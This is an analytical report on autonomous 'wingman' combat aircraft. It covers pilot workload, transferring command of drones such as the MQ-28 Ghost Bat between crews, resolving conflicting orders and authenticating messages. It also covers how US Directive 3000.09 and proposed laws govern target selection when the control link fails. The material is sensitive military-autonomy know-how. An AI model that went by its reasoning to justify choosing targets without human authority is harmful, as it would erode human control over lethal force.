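Air Force headquarters is already revising its flying rules, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes on operating these aircraft. Search, who reviewed the drafts, says they do not teach operators to tell a clever action from a malfunction. He proposes an "agent manual" covering all aircraft with this kind of software, as existing Air Force manuals do for flight testing or medical evacuation across many aircraft types. He considers advice to "expect the unexpected" too vague to be useful and the Pentagon's directive the wrong place for such detail. He also doesn't want senior leaders to dictate how units use the aircraft in combat.

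The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may not match how hard they are for people. For example, an agent that learned to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Simulations would map how reliably the agent performs each task, so the operator would see a probability instead of relying on a feeling. Search admits that these probabilities will be hard to calculate, because sensor data in combat may be worse than in training, and a bug in the latest update could make the agent unreliable however well it had performed in practice.

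He also counts the operator's attention as part of the link, because an order delayed by a busy pilot affects the wingman in the same way as one delayed by jamming. A person landing aircraft with a joystick can fly only one at a time, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for only one instruction every five minutes. Under the manual, a task would therefore be rated as harder when it needs more commands than the operator can give. His approach would cover delays caused by a busy pilot, which the civil definition of a lost link leaves out.

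### Whether to stop a surprising aircraft

Search's own decision in flight is good evidence for the habit he criticises, because even a clever turn can be dangerous if nearby pilots do not expect it. He put the aircraft on a heading that everyone expected without waiting to find out whether the software's turn was clever, partly because another surprise could cause a collision.

Whether to stop the aircraft depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that stopping an unexpected but good action loses 1 unit of value, and letting a fault continue beside a crewed fighter loses 1,000. Stopping is then better whenever the chance of a fault is above about 0.1%. Over empty sea, where a faulty turn might waste a little fuel and lose only 2 units, the chance would have to exceed one in three. Search is probably right about the empty sea and wrong about close formation,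 at least until pilots know far more about the software.

The calculation assumes that stopping is safe. It was safe in the test because the team had chosen the heading in advance and no enemy was present. In combat, flying straight could take the wingman towards a missile it was turning to avoid. The command to stop also has to arrive in time, since a late one could interrupt the wingman's recovery from a mistake. Operators therefore need a safe action for each stage of the mission, and the wingman must be able to carry it out without them.

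The probability of a fault is also hard to know when it matters. A surprising action may mean that the software has found a better plan, or that conditions no longer resemble its training. The second explanation becomes more likely when sensors are failing or an enemy is sending false signals. Search's reliability maps would help, and operators could use them to decide which surprising actions to stop at once and which to tolerate. Used that way, his manual would strengthen the safety case for stopping.

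Jensen, by contrast, thinks trust comes from repeatedly seeing the aircraft do what you expected. Pilots who agree with him may reward predictable software, and their opinions will affect what suppliers earn, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets operators' needs and takes account of their feedback. Search fears that excessive caution will turn the programme into "just another drone". The two views can be reconciled. If the wingman reliably stays inside its assigned block of airspace, keeps its distance from other aircraft and holds fire, the lead pilot does not need to predict every turn, and the wingman can otherwise be as inventive as Search wants.

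Pilots can judge most surprises more fairly after landing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool that combines flight data with pre-mission information so that pilots can query it quickly. Jensen would like a language model to explain what the wingman did and why. That could save hours of reading code, but a fluent explanation may not match the calculation behind the wingman's action. Pilots would still need the recorded data.

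### The cost of asking the pilot

A wingman can ask the lead pilot what to do when a situation is uncertain, but this needs care because it adds to the pilot's mental load. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation conference that the mental load on operators in general was already "literally overwhelming" them. He warned that connecting all the sensors and aircraft risks "drowning people in the data", Trevithick reports. Cropsey wants pilots to face fairly simple, intuitive decisions, however complex the system behind them.

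The number of wingmen makes this harder. Kendall spoke in 2024 of three to five for each fighter, and said that the service was discussing more. Trevithick notes proposals that range from three to eight. Suppose that each wingman asks a question every two minutes on average, and that the pilot needs an average of 15 seconds to understand and answer it. A standard queueing formula then gives the average wait before the pilot turns to a new question, if the questions arrive at random and the pilot does nothing else:

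| Wingmen | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A real fight would be worse, because the pilot also has a fighter to fly and one new threat could make every wingman uncertain at once, so their questions would arrive together. With Search's limit of one instruction every five minutes, four wingmen would send ten questions in the time the pilot could answer one.

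A rule requiring software to ask the pilot whenever it is unsure fails when the pilot is needed most. It also looks safer in tests than it is, because a test pilot with one wingman and no enemy can answer nearly every question. In a battle, each extra question delays the answers to the others. The pilot may start approving requests without reading them, and the wingman will act on those approvals as if the pilot had considered them.

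Some of the evidence is encouraging. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said pilots in the simulator at first wanted all the information and control over every small action, but after watching the software perform a task hundreds of times, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions, like plays in American football. Jensen called the current burden "quite high" but expects it to fall as the software improves. Kendall reports that in simulations, pilots with wingmen easily beat those without and lost no crewed fighters.

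Less information on the display makes the pilot's work easier but leaves the pilot less prepared for a sudden question. Better software will probably handle the easy cases itself, leaving the pilot fewer but harder questions, and 15 seconds may not be enough to answer them.

Asking the pilot still makes sense when the pilot probably has information that the wingman lacks and can answer before the decision is due. The wingman could ask early, send one combined question for the whole formation, and state what it will do if nobody replies. For a detour around a storm, it could announce the new route and fly it unless the pilot objects. For a missile launch, it would have to hold fire if the pilot did not reply.

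## Ghost Bat and the transfer of control between crews

A lead pilot who is too busy to answer a wingman's questions could hand control of the wingman to someone else. Tests of Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat have covered parts of this arrangement. Boeing's Australian division developed the uncrewed jet with the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF), and operators have controlled it from the ground and from a radar aircraft. Once several people can command the same wingman, its designers have to decide whose commands it should follow.

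### Who controlled the Ghost Bat

Two people in a ground control station normally operate the aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). A launch and recovery operator handles take-off and landing, and a mission execution operator runs the mission. In *RAAF takes control of Ghost Bat for first time*, Kuper (2024) quotes Boeing's programme director as saying that the launch and recovery operator takes the aircraft back after the mission and oversees it until it stops. Even a routine flight therefore involves two transfers of control.

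Operators can also work from another aircraft. In a trial Boeing (2025) announced in June, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail took control of two airborne Ghost Bats and a simulated third for a mission against an aerial target. The E-7A is a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew of controllers who track and direct other aircraft. By September, Ghost Bats had made over 130 flights totalling more than 150 hours, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025).

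On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) describes the sequence. An E-7A, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and the Ghost Bat took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, becoming responsible for its safety and for overseeing the attack. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, then found and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, the E-7A crew gave permission to fire, and the Ghost Bat launched an AIM-120 missile.

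In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the RAAF, said that the E-7A's custodian "provided the command authorities" to fire, so the person who controlled the Ghost Bat also authorised the shot. The ground crew presumably controlled it first, but neither Boeing nor the RAAF explained how the two crews confirmed the handover or who took control for the landing.

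The Super Hornet's crew was closer to the Ghost Bat and had found the target, but an operator aboard the E-7A was in charge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* points out that this differs from the usual concept, in which the fighter controls the wingman. An operator at a console has more time to answer questions because they have no aircraft to fly, but the crew with the information is then not the one with the authority. If the E-7A's link to the Ghost Bat had failed just before the shot, the Ghost Bat could not have received permission to fire, even though a fighter crew flying alongside was tracking the target. If the Super Hornet's link to the E-7A had failed instead, the operator would have had to decide using old information.

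A year later, authority over the weapon was in a different place again. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, report that a Ghost Bat flew itself to a release point at a range in California, where a Boeing employee at a ground station authorised the bomb's release. In both tests, a human decided whether to use the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* likewise reserves that decision "exclusively" for a human operator, but such a rule does not specify which human should make it.

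### An F-35 pilot on the ground

In May 2026, GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft division of General Atomics, announced a test in which an F-35 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger. The pilot entered tasks on a cockpit tablet, and a low-orbit satellite network carried them to the drone. The drone's software turned the tasks into manoeuvres and route changes. The MQ-20 also sent back tracks of other aircraft, based on the positions they broadcast.

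The F-35 was parked during the test. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) adds that the company did not disclose the date and it is unclear whether the fighter later joined the MQ-20 in the air. A pilot in a parked aircraft has no fight to manage, so the test provides little evidence about workload. By contrast, the F-22 pilot who commanded a YFQ-44A in October 2026 was flying.

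The F-35 test shows that the person giving the orders need not be near the wingman. At Woomera, the fighter was next to the Ghost Bat but somebody else had control, whereas the F-35 pilot had control from beyond direct radio range. According to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, a network of many low-orbit satellites is meant to cope better with jamming than older satellite links alone. GA-ASI did not report jamming the link to check this, or transferring control to a second operator.

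### From the cockpit to the command centre

If a satellite can connect a wingman to almost anyone, air forces can choose who commands it according to the mission. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, weighs a pilot in the fight, who can react quickly to surprises, against a command centre, whose staff see more of the war and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most.

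| Who commands | Missions that suit the arrangement | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in a fighter | Hunting enemy aircraft, attacking air defences, searching for mobile ground targets | A fast, high-capacity link to the wingman |
| Controller in a radar aircraft | Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Direct radio, or a relay at longer range |
| Command centre on the ground | Planned strikes on supply lines, escorting long-range missiles, area defence | Satellite or a chain of relays |
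| Controller with ground troops | Strikes close to friendly soldiers | Radio from the ground, which hills can block, or a relay |

CSIS specifies the link only for the fighter pilot. The other links in the table follow from where the operator would be.

In CSIS's cockpit scenario, two F-35s, each with four wingmen, meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader sends the wingmen to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back and consult a radar aircraft or the command centre. The pilot needs a few prepared tasks to choose from, because there is no time to write new ones.

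In another CSIS example, F-35s and their wingmen are looking for enemy fighters when the command centre learns that others are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre could send the wingmen to defend it. CSIS accepts that the F-35s would then continue at greater risk, but does not discuss what the wingmen should do if the flight leader orders them to stay.

The trade-off is plausible, but CSIS developed it from hypothetical campaigns and recommends testing it with war games and experiments. The scenario also assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space. That assumption favours the command centre, because its orders have the furthest to travel. If satellites fail, the crew of a nearby fighter or radar aircraft may be the only operators left. An air force that plans to command wingmen from the ground therefore needs a way to transfer control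 to a cockpit, preferably before the link fails.

### Handing over and taking back

Engineers have shown that such a transfer can work in both directions. In September 2026, operators in Texas used a portable tablet to take control of an uncrewed helicopter from a team more than 20 kilometres away, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). They commanded a series of autonomous manoeuvres and then gave control back. The helicopter was a cargo aircraft, and the account comes from its manufacturer, which did not report testing what happens if a message is lost halfway through the transfer.

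Air forces are also preparing to share wingmen across borders. Trimble (2026), in *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S*, reports that common software interfaces will make it technically possible for American and Australian pilots to take turns controlling one Ghost Bat. The rules for sharing control are less developed. Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*, reports that the commander of American air forces in the Pacific said the two countries can start examining command arrangements and "authorities" as the work evolves.

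After a transfer, the old operator, the new operator and the aircraft must have the same information about who is in command. Suppose a lead pilot offers control of a wingman to a controller, who accepts, but the acceptance never reaches the pilot. Both then expect to command the wingman, and both may send it orders. Adding confirmations cannot remove the uncertainty, because of the two generals problem.

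The wingman could use its own record to determine who is in control. It would number each period of control, such as 7 for the pilot and 8 for the controller, and carry out only orders marked with the current number. Once it had recorded the change to 8, it would reject a delayed order marked 7 and could notify the pilot that the controller was in control. Computer scientists use similar numbers, called fencing tokens, to stop a program whose access has expired from overwriting a shared file.

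The numbers prevent two people from commanding the wingman at once, but they can leave no one in command. If the controller never learns that the transfer succeeded, the wingman will reject the pilot's orders while the controller sends none. The crews could agree beforehand that control returns to the pilot unless the controller sends a first order within, say, 20 seconds. While waiting for that order, the wingman would continue its last task with its weapons disabled.

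### Stay or go home

Two people can give conflicting orders even when the handover is perfect. Both orders come from people with a legitimate reason to give them, whereas at Überlingen a controller's order conflicted with an automatic system's.

Suppose a wingman is on patrol under a lead pilot's control. At 10:00:00 a controller in a radar aircraft orders it home, because a friendly warship is about to fire missiles through its patrol area. The lead pilot has not heard about this. At 10:00:20 the pilot orders the wingman to stay, because its radar is the only one tracking an enemy fighter. The pilot's order arrives by direct radio at 10:00:22. The controller's order goes through a congested relay and arrives at 10:00:45.

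If the wingman obeys whichever order arrives last, it stays at first and then goes home. With a faster relay, the order to go home would have arrived first and the wingman would have ended up staying, so the result depends on a delay that neither person chose. Obeying the order sent last removes this problem, provided the clocks agree to well within 20 seconds. But then the wingman stays in the path of the missiles, because the pilot gave the later order without knowing about them. If the two operators learn of the conflict and keep repeating their orders, the wingman will turn back and forth.

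If the wingman obeys the highest-ranking officer and the controller is senior, it goes home, which is the better result here. But suppose the warship cancels its launch at 10:00:10 and the lead pilot hears this by voice radio before ordering the wingman to stay. The senior officer's order is now out of date, and if the wingman obeys it, it loses track of the enemy fighter for no reason. Rank also does not determine who leads in the air, where a junior flight lead may command a more senior pilot. The rule also cannot resolve a conflict between officers of the same rank.

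If the wingman obeys the **current holder of control**, it stays, because the lead pilot has control. This rule is the closest of the four to the arrangement at Woomera, where authority to fire came with custodianship. It gives the same answer whatever order the messages arrive in, and everyone can know that answer in advance. It fails here because the wingman ignores a correct warning from someone without control. It would also fail if the lead pilot had been shot down and could no longer transfer the wingman to anyone.

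A wingman that receives conflicting orders could follow the most cautious one, though that order can be hard to identify. Going home protects the wingman but may endanger the lead pilot, who loses the only radar track of an approaching enemy. Designers would have to decide whose safety counts, and any operator could end the mission by ordering the wingman home. Caution is easier to define for weapons, where it usually means holding fire.

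The third rule is the best starting point, but it needs exceptions for some kinds of decision. To keep the wingman away from the missiles, the controller would need only the authority to close a piece of airspace, not authority over the whole mission. The controller could then order the wingman to "leave this area by 10:03", and it could move away and perhaps keep tracking the enemy from another position. Similarly, any operator on an agreed list could order it to hold fire, but only the holder of control could permit it to shoot.

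Each order could also include the number of the last message its sender had seen. The wingman could then tell whether the lead pilot had overruled the controller's order or had said "stay" without seeing it. If the pilot had not seen the order, the wingman should send the pilot the controller's reason and ask for a new decision. If the pilot does not answer before 10:03, the wingman should leave the area.

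### Checking who sent an order

These rules all assume that both orders are genuine. A forged order does not reflect an operator's decision, so the wingman has to authenticate a message before it considers the order. It must check that an authorised sender produced the message, that nobody altered it, and that it is not a replay of an old one. If the message passes, the wingman then checks whether the sender has authority over this kind of decision.

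If the aircraft doesn't check orders carefully enough, an outsider can command it, but rejecting a genuine order can be just as serious. For example, the aircraft might reject a "hold fire" that the lead pilot sent after learning that the target is friendly. Sharing wingmen between countries makes this mistake more likely, because an American pilot who takes over a Ghost Bat during a battle needs credentials that the aircraft already recognises. Authorising more operators reduces wrongly rejected orders but creates more credentials that somebody could misuse.

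The age limit on messages involves the same compromise. In the example, the controller's order was 45 seconds old when it arrived, so a 30-second limit would have discarded it even though it was genuine and still correct. A longer limit for all messages would be dangerous for permission to fire, because in 45 seconds the target might have moved behind an airliner. Permission to fire should therefore expire within seconds, while an order to hold fire should stay in force until an authorised operator cancels it.

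The wingman should not treat an order as more likely to be forged because it conflicts with its own assessment. Software that treated surprising orders as probably fake would reject the orders that call for deference. Stricter checks for drastic orders, such as an order to crash the aircraft deliberately, should depend on the type of order, not on whether it matches the software's assessment.

When a message fails the check, the wingman should keep following its last valid order and report the failure to its operators over any working link. It should also leave its lost-link timer running, because if invalid messages counted as contact, a stream of them would keep the wingman waiting for an operator who could not reach it.

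## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

A wingman whose lost-link timer has run out cannot ask anyone for permission to fire. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs whether an American wingman may then choose a target by itself. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

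Under both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, a wingman that has lost contact may attack a target that its operator selected beforehand. It may not choose a new target unless senior officials have approved the wingman as an autonomous weapon. A sentence about lost communications made most of this clear in the 2012 version, but the 2023 version has no such sentence, so readers have to infer it from definitions and approval rules.

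### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapon systems mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is operator-supervised if operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

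A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight (a small formation) of enemy aircraft. A general class of target or a particular model of aircraft does not count.

In a semi-autonomous attack, software can find, track and identify possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A missile that finds its target after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it in a way that makes the selected targets the only ones it is likely to find. A missile already in the air can therefore keep flying if the link fails.

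The definitions imply different consequences when a wingman loses its link:

| Category | Who selects the target | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Can attack targets already selected, but no new ones |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Can still select targets, but nobody can stop it |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Can still select targets |

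The definition of the supervised category requires that operators be able to stop an attack even when the weapon has failed, and the Pentagon counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Read literally, the definition excludes a wingman in jammed airspace if it can receive a stop command only by radio.

An aircraft's category depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what its software can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Current American wingman tests also fit the semi-autonomous category, because a person authorises each shot.

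### The sentence that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule did not require the aircraft to return to base or hold fire. It covered degraded links as well as lost ones, so slow messages would not have allowed a wingman to start choosing its own targets.

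The directive allowed the Pentagon to approve a weapon that broke the rule if two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, both before formal development and before the weapon entered service.

The 2023 directive relies mainly on a similar review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A wingman programmed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

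Both versions also limit how an attack may continue. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended had to stop or "seek" more operator input. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other conditions, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". The change matters when the link is down, because a wingman can seek input by sending a message that nobody receives. Under the 2023 wording, a wingman that cannot complete its attack within those limits must stop unless an operator answers.

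But the duty to stop applies only when the wingman cannot keep the attack within its limits. If the target is still inside the permitted area and the permitted time has not run out, losing the link does not by itself require the wingman to break off.

### Whether the result is the same

The two versions give nearly the same result for a wingman that works as intended, but they differ more when something goes wrong. Suppose a wingman's link fails, and a software fault then makes it confuse two radar tracks and attack an aircraft that nobody selected. Under the 2012 rule, the design would have broken an explicit requirement. Under the 2023 directive, the wingman would still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode. Officials would instead have to ask whether its makers had done enough to reduce the risk of failure. The directive adds that minimising failures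 does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

The 2023 version exempts more defensive uses of supervised weapons from senior review. The 2012 version already exempted the defence of crewed bases and platforms against urgent or mass attacks. The Department of Defense has since added the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, and allowed weapons elsewhere on a network to help defend a crewed platform. A wingman that has not been through senior review might therefore be allowed to shoot down a missile heading for the lead pilot's fighter. The exemption covers only equipment ("materiel") targets. A missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter does. An operator must also be supervising, so the exemption is hardest to rely on when the link has failed, which may be when the lead pilot most needs help.

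Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and made only minor clarifications and refinements, according to Inside Defense. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) attributes the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. These reasons do not explain why the lost-link sentence was deleted, and no official explanation has come to light.

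The drafters probably thought the old sentence was redundant, because the new wording about modes of operation covers much of what it said and appears in the same place, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But an explicit rule is easier for a pilot to remember, for an engineer to build in and for a tester to check. The tester can cut the link, present a new target and see whether the wingman attacks it.

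### Four fighters that split up

Suppose that at 10:00 a lead pilot selects a flight of four enemy fighters and permits a wingman to attack them inside a marked area until 10:10. The link fails at 10:01. A minute later, the four fighters split into two pairs. What a semi-autonomous wingman may do next depends on what its sensors have seen:

| After the link fails | Did the pilot select these aircraft? | What the wingman may do |
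|---|---|---|
| It tracks all four fighters without a break | Yes, on the most natural reading | Attack inside the area until 10:10 |
| One pair leaves the marked area | Yes | Stop attacking that pair |
| It loses one pair for 40 seconds, then finds two fighters of the same model | Unknown | Hold fire on that pair |
| A fifth fighter joins one of the pairs | Not the fifth | Leave the fifth fighter alone |

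The directive does not settle whether a group of aircraft remains selected after it breaks up. The most natural reading is that it does as long as the wingman tracks every aircraft, because they are still the four the pilot chose. But the pilot may have chosen them because they were flying towards a tanker, and if one pair has turned for home, the reason for attacking that pair may be gone. The pilot could cover this by adding a condition beforehand, such as attacking only fighters that are still approaching the tanker.

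Breaks in tracking are a bigger problem. In a 40-second break, a fighter flying at 300 metres a second can travel 12 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres. In a crowded battle, other aircraft of the same model might be there too. If the wingman picks two aircraft because they look like the original targets, it is selecting by type, which the definition of a specific target group rules out.

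Just Security describes a similar problem on land. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks supposedly from the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike. The article calls on the Pentagon to clarify how strictly the definition limits such a group.

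Even with perfect tracking, the wingman could carry out an attack that the operator has cancelled, because a cancellation sent after 10:01 cannot reach it. The directive requires the attack to stay within the operator's intentions, but the wingman has only the intentions it received before the link failed. Making the permission expire sooner would reduce this risk, but more permissions would expire before the wingman could attack.

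### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the military's use of AI. It orders Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That aim does not settle what a wingman should do when its link fails, because stopping respects the chain of command, but continuing within the limits its commander set arguably does too.

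Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who should provide it. One expert it quotes, Tsotniashvili, argues that this ambiguity benefits those who deploy the weapons.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed update could weaken testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. They covered:

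- how the new directive would prevent attacks on American forces by their own side
- whether enemies want to exploit accidents to turn host countries against American bases
- how the Pentagon balances speed against enemy attempts to cause such accidents
- what protects civilians in host countries
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory
- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm

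Gallego's question about enemy manipulation also applies to lost links, though he did not ask about them directly. An enemy could jam a wingman's link, cutting off the person most likely to notice deception, and then feed its sensors false signals. If the wingman can choose new targets while the link is down, the enemy may be able to steer it towards a friendly aircraft.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been public by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. An unpublished revision is possible. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of any change, but it can do so in private. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is preparing a new command, which Hegseth proposed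 in October.

### Draft rules in Congress

Congress could put limits into law that the Pentagon could not change by itself. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require that operators be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in or end their operation. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection.

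These requirements are difficult to apply to a wingman that has lost its link. Nobody can take manual control of an aircraft with no cockpit unless its radio works. The aircraft would therefore have to carry out the fail-safe alone, for example by disabling its weapons until contact returns. The records would help investigators after an attack but could not stop one.

The committee based its rules largely on a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require people to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently, but it would let some operate without continuous human monitoring. The defence secretary must judge an exempted weapon safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, and any one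 of them can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The bill's ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply.

This exception could suit a wingman that expects to lose its link. It would sensibly require officials to compare the wingman with the other weapons they might use. For example, an unsupervised wingman with good sensors might be safer than an older missile that cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry. But the comparison should assume the link has failed, because a wingman that performs well with live data from a fighter may perform much worse without it.

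Another U.S. Senate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), defines autonomy more broadly than the Pentagon does. Under the bill, a weapon is autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication, while the Pentagon's definition requires it to both select and engage them. In the four-fighter example, a wingman that attacks aircraft its pilot selected before the link failed is semi-autonomous under the directive, but it could count as autonomous under the bill because it engages them without further contact.

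The House's own draft is lighter. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures would be useful when crews transfer control of a wingman, since investigators would need to know who was in charge when the link failed.

The Senate committee's rules do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had passed its version of the defence act by 216 votes to 212. Both chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a related spending bill, still refers to the defence act by its Senate bill number.

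### The case for more latitude

Supporters of greater autonomy can point out that limiting a wingman to targets selected before the link failed gives an enemy a reason to jam. If new enemy fighters then appear, this rule, meant to keep people in control, may stop the wingman from firing the only missiles within range, and the lead pilot could die as a result.

This is a serious drawback, but the wingman can still attack every aircraft that the pilot selected before the link failed, and it can use its sensors, jam enemy radars or draw enemy fighters away. Pilots who expect jamming can also select targets earlier. The drawback is most serious when an unexpected attacker threatens the lead pilot, and the Pentagon could address that case with a narrow, approved mode for defending crewed aircraft.

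A second argument is that a person can exercise judgement before the moment of firing. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person can assess the conditions, decide to send the weapon, and let it operate by itself. On this view, a commander who sends a wingman into an area that contains only enemy aircraft has already exercised judgement over each shot.

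That works best when the area is small, the mission is short and civilians are absent. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. A military radar gives off a distinctive signal that rarely comes from anything else. Aircraft are harder to tell apart, since an airliner, an ally and an enemy may all fly through the same airspace within an hour.

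Advocates also argue that other countries will not wait. Ukrainian intelligence describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that works in jammed areas and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In a January 2026 memo about AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But a rival's use of such a weapon does not show that the weapon chooses targets well. The Pentagon can also move quickly while keeping a lost-link rule, by fielding thousands of wingmen that attack only what their pilots select.

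Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how much such a rule permits. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing their radio signal. But the operation didn't involve the hardest part of the four-fighter problem, because parked aircraft can't split up.

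### The case for tighter limits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that semi-autonomous operation should be the default and full autonomy an exception tailored to a particular mission. It also recommends a minimum time for operators to consider each attack, because a person with less than a few seconds may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. The minimum would help a busy lead pilot with several wingmen. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule.

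On a slow link, a minimum time would make each approval older when it arrived, so the wingman would have to check that the situation still matched the one the pilot approved. The added delay is a reason to design the approval carefully, for example by attaching conditions, but it does not justify letting the wingman choose alone.

Three members of the House proposed a stricter law in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon. Because the requirement offers alternatives, a pilot's approval before the link fails might satisfy it. The bill would restrict wingmen more through another provision, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI for five years. A wingman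 that has lost its link has no commander to do this, so it could not attack a new target that its own software had found.

Critics could argue that strict rules encourage pilots to select too many targets in advance. A pilot who knows that the link may fail could mark every contact as a target, following the wording of the rule while exercising very little judgement. The limit to specific target groups helps, since a pilot cannot lawfully select "everything that flies" under the directive. Short expiry times also help, but neither measure prevents a hurried pilot from selecting the wrong aircraft.

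The 2012 sentence would still be a good default for the next directive. It lets a wingman finish an attack that a person chose, and it keeps an enemy from widening the wingman's authority by jamming the link. The Pentagon should add that a selection lapses when the wingman loses track of the target or the permission expires. It could keep senior review for exceptions and require anyone proposing one to show that the wingman identifies targets reliably with its link cut and its sensors under attack.

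## A mathematical rule for waiting, acting or aborting

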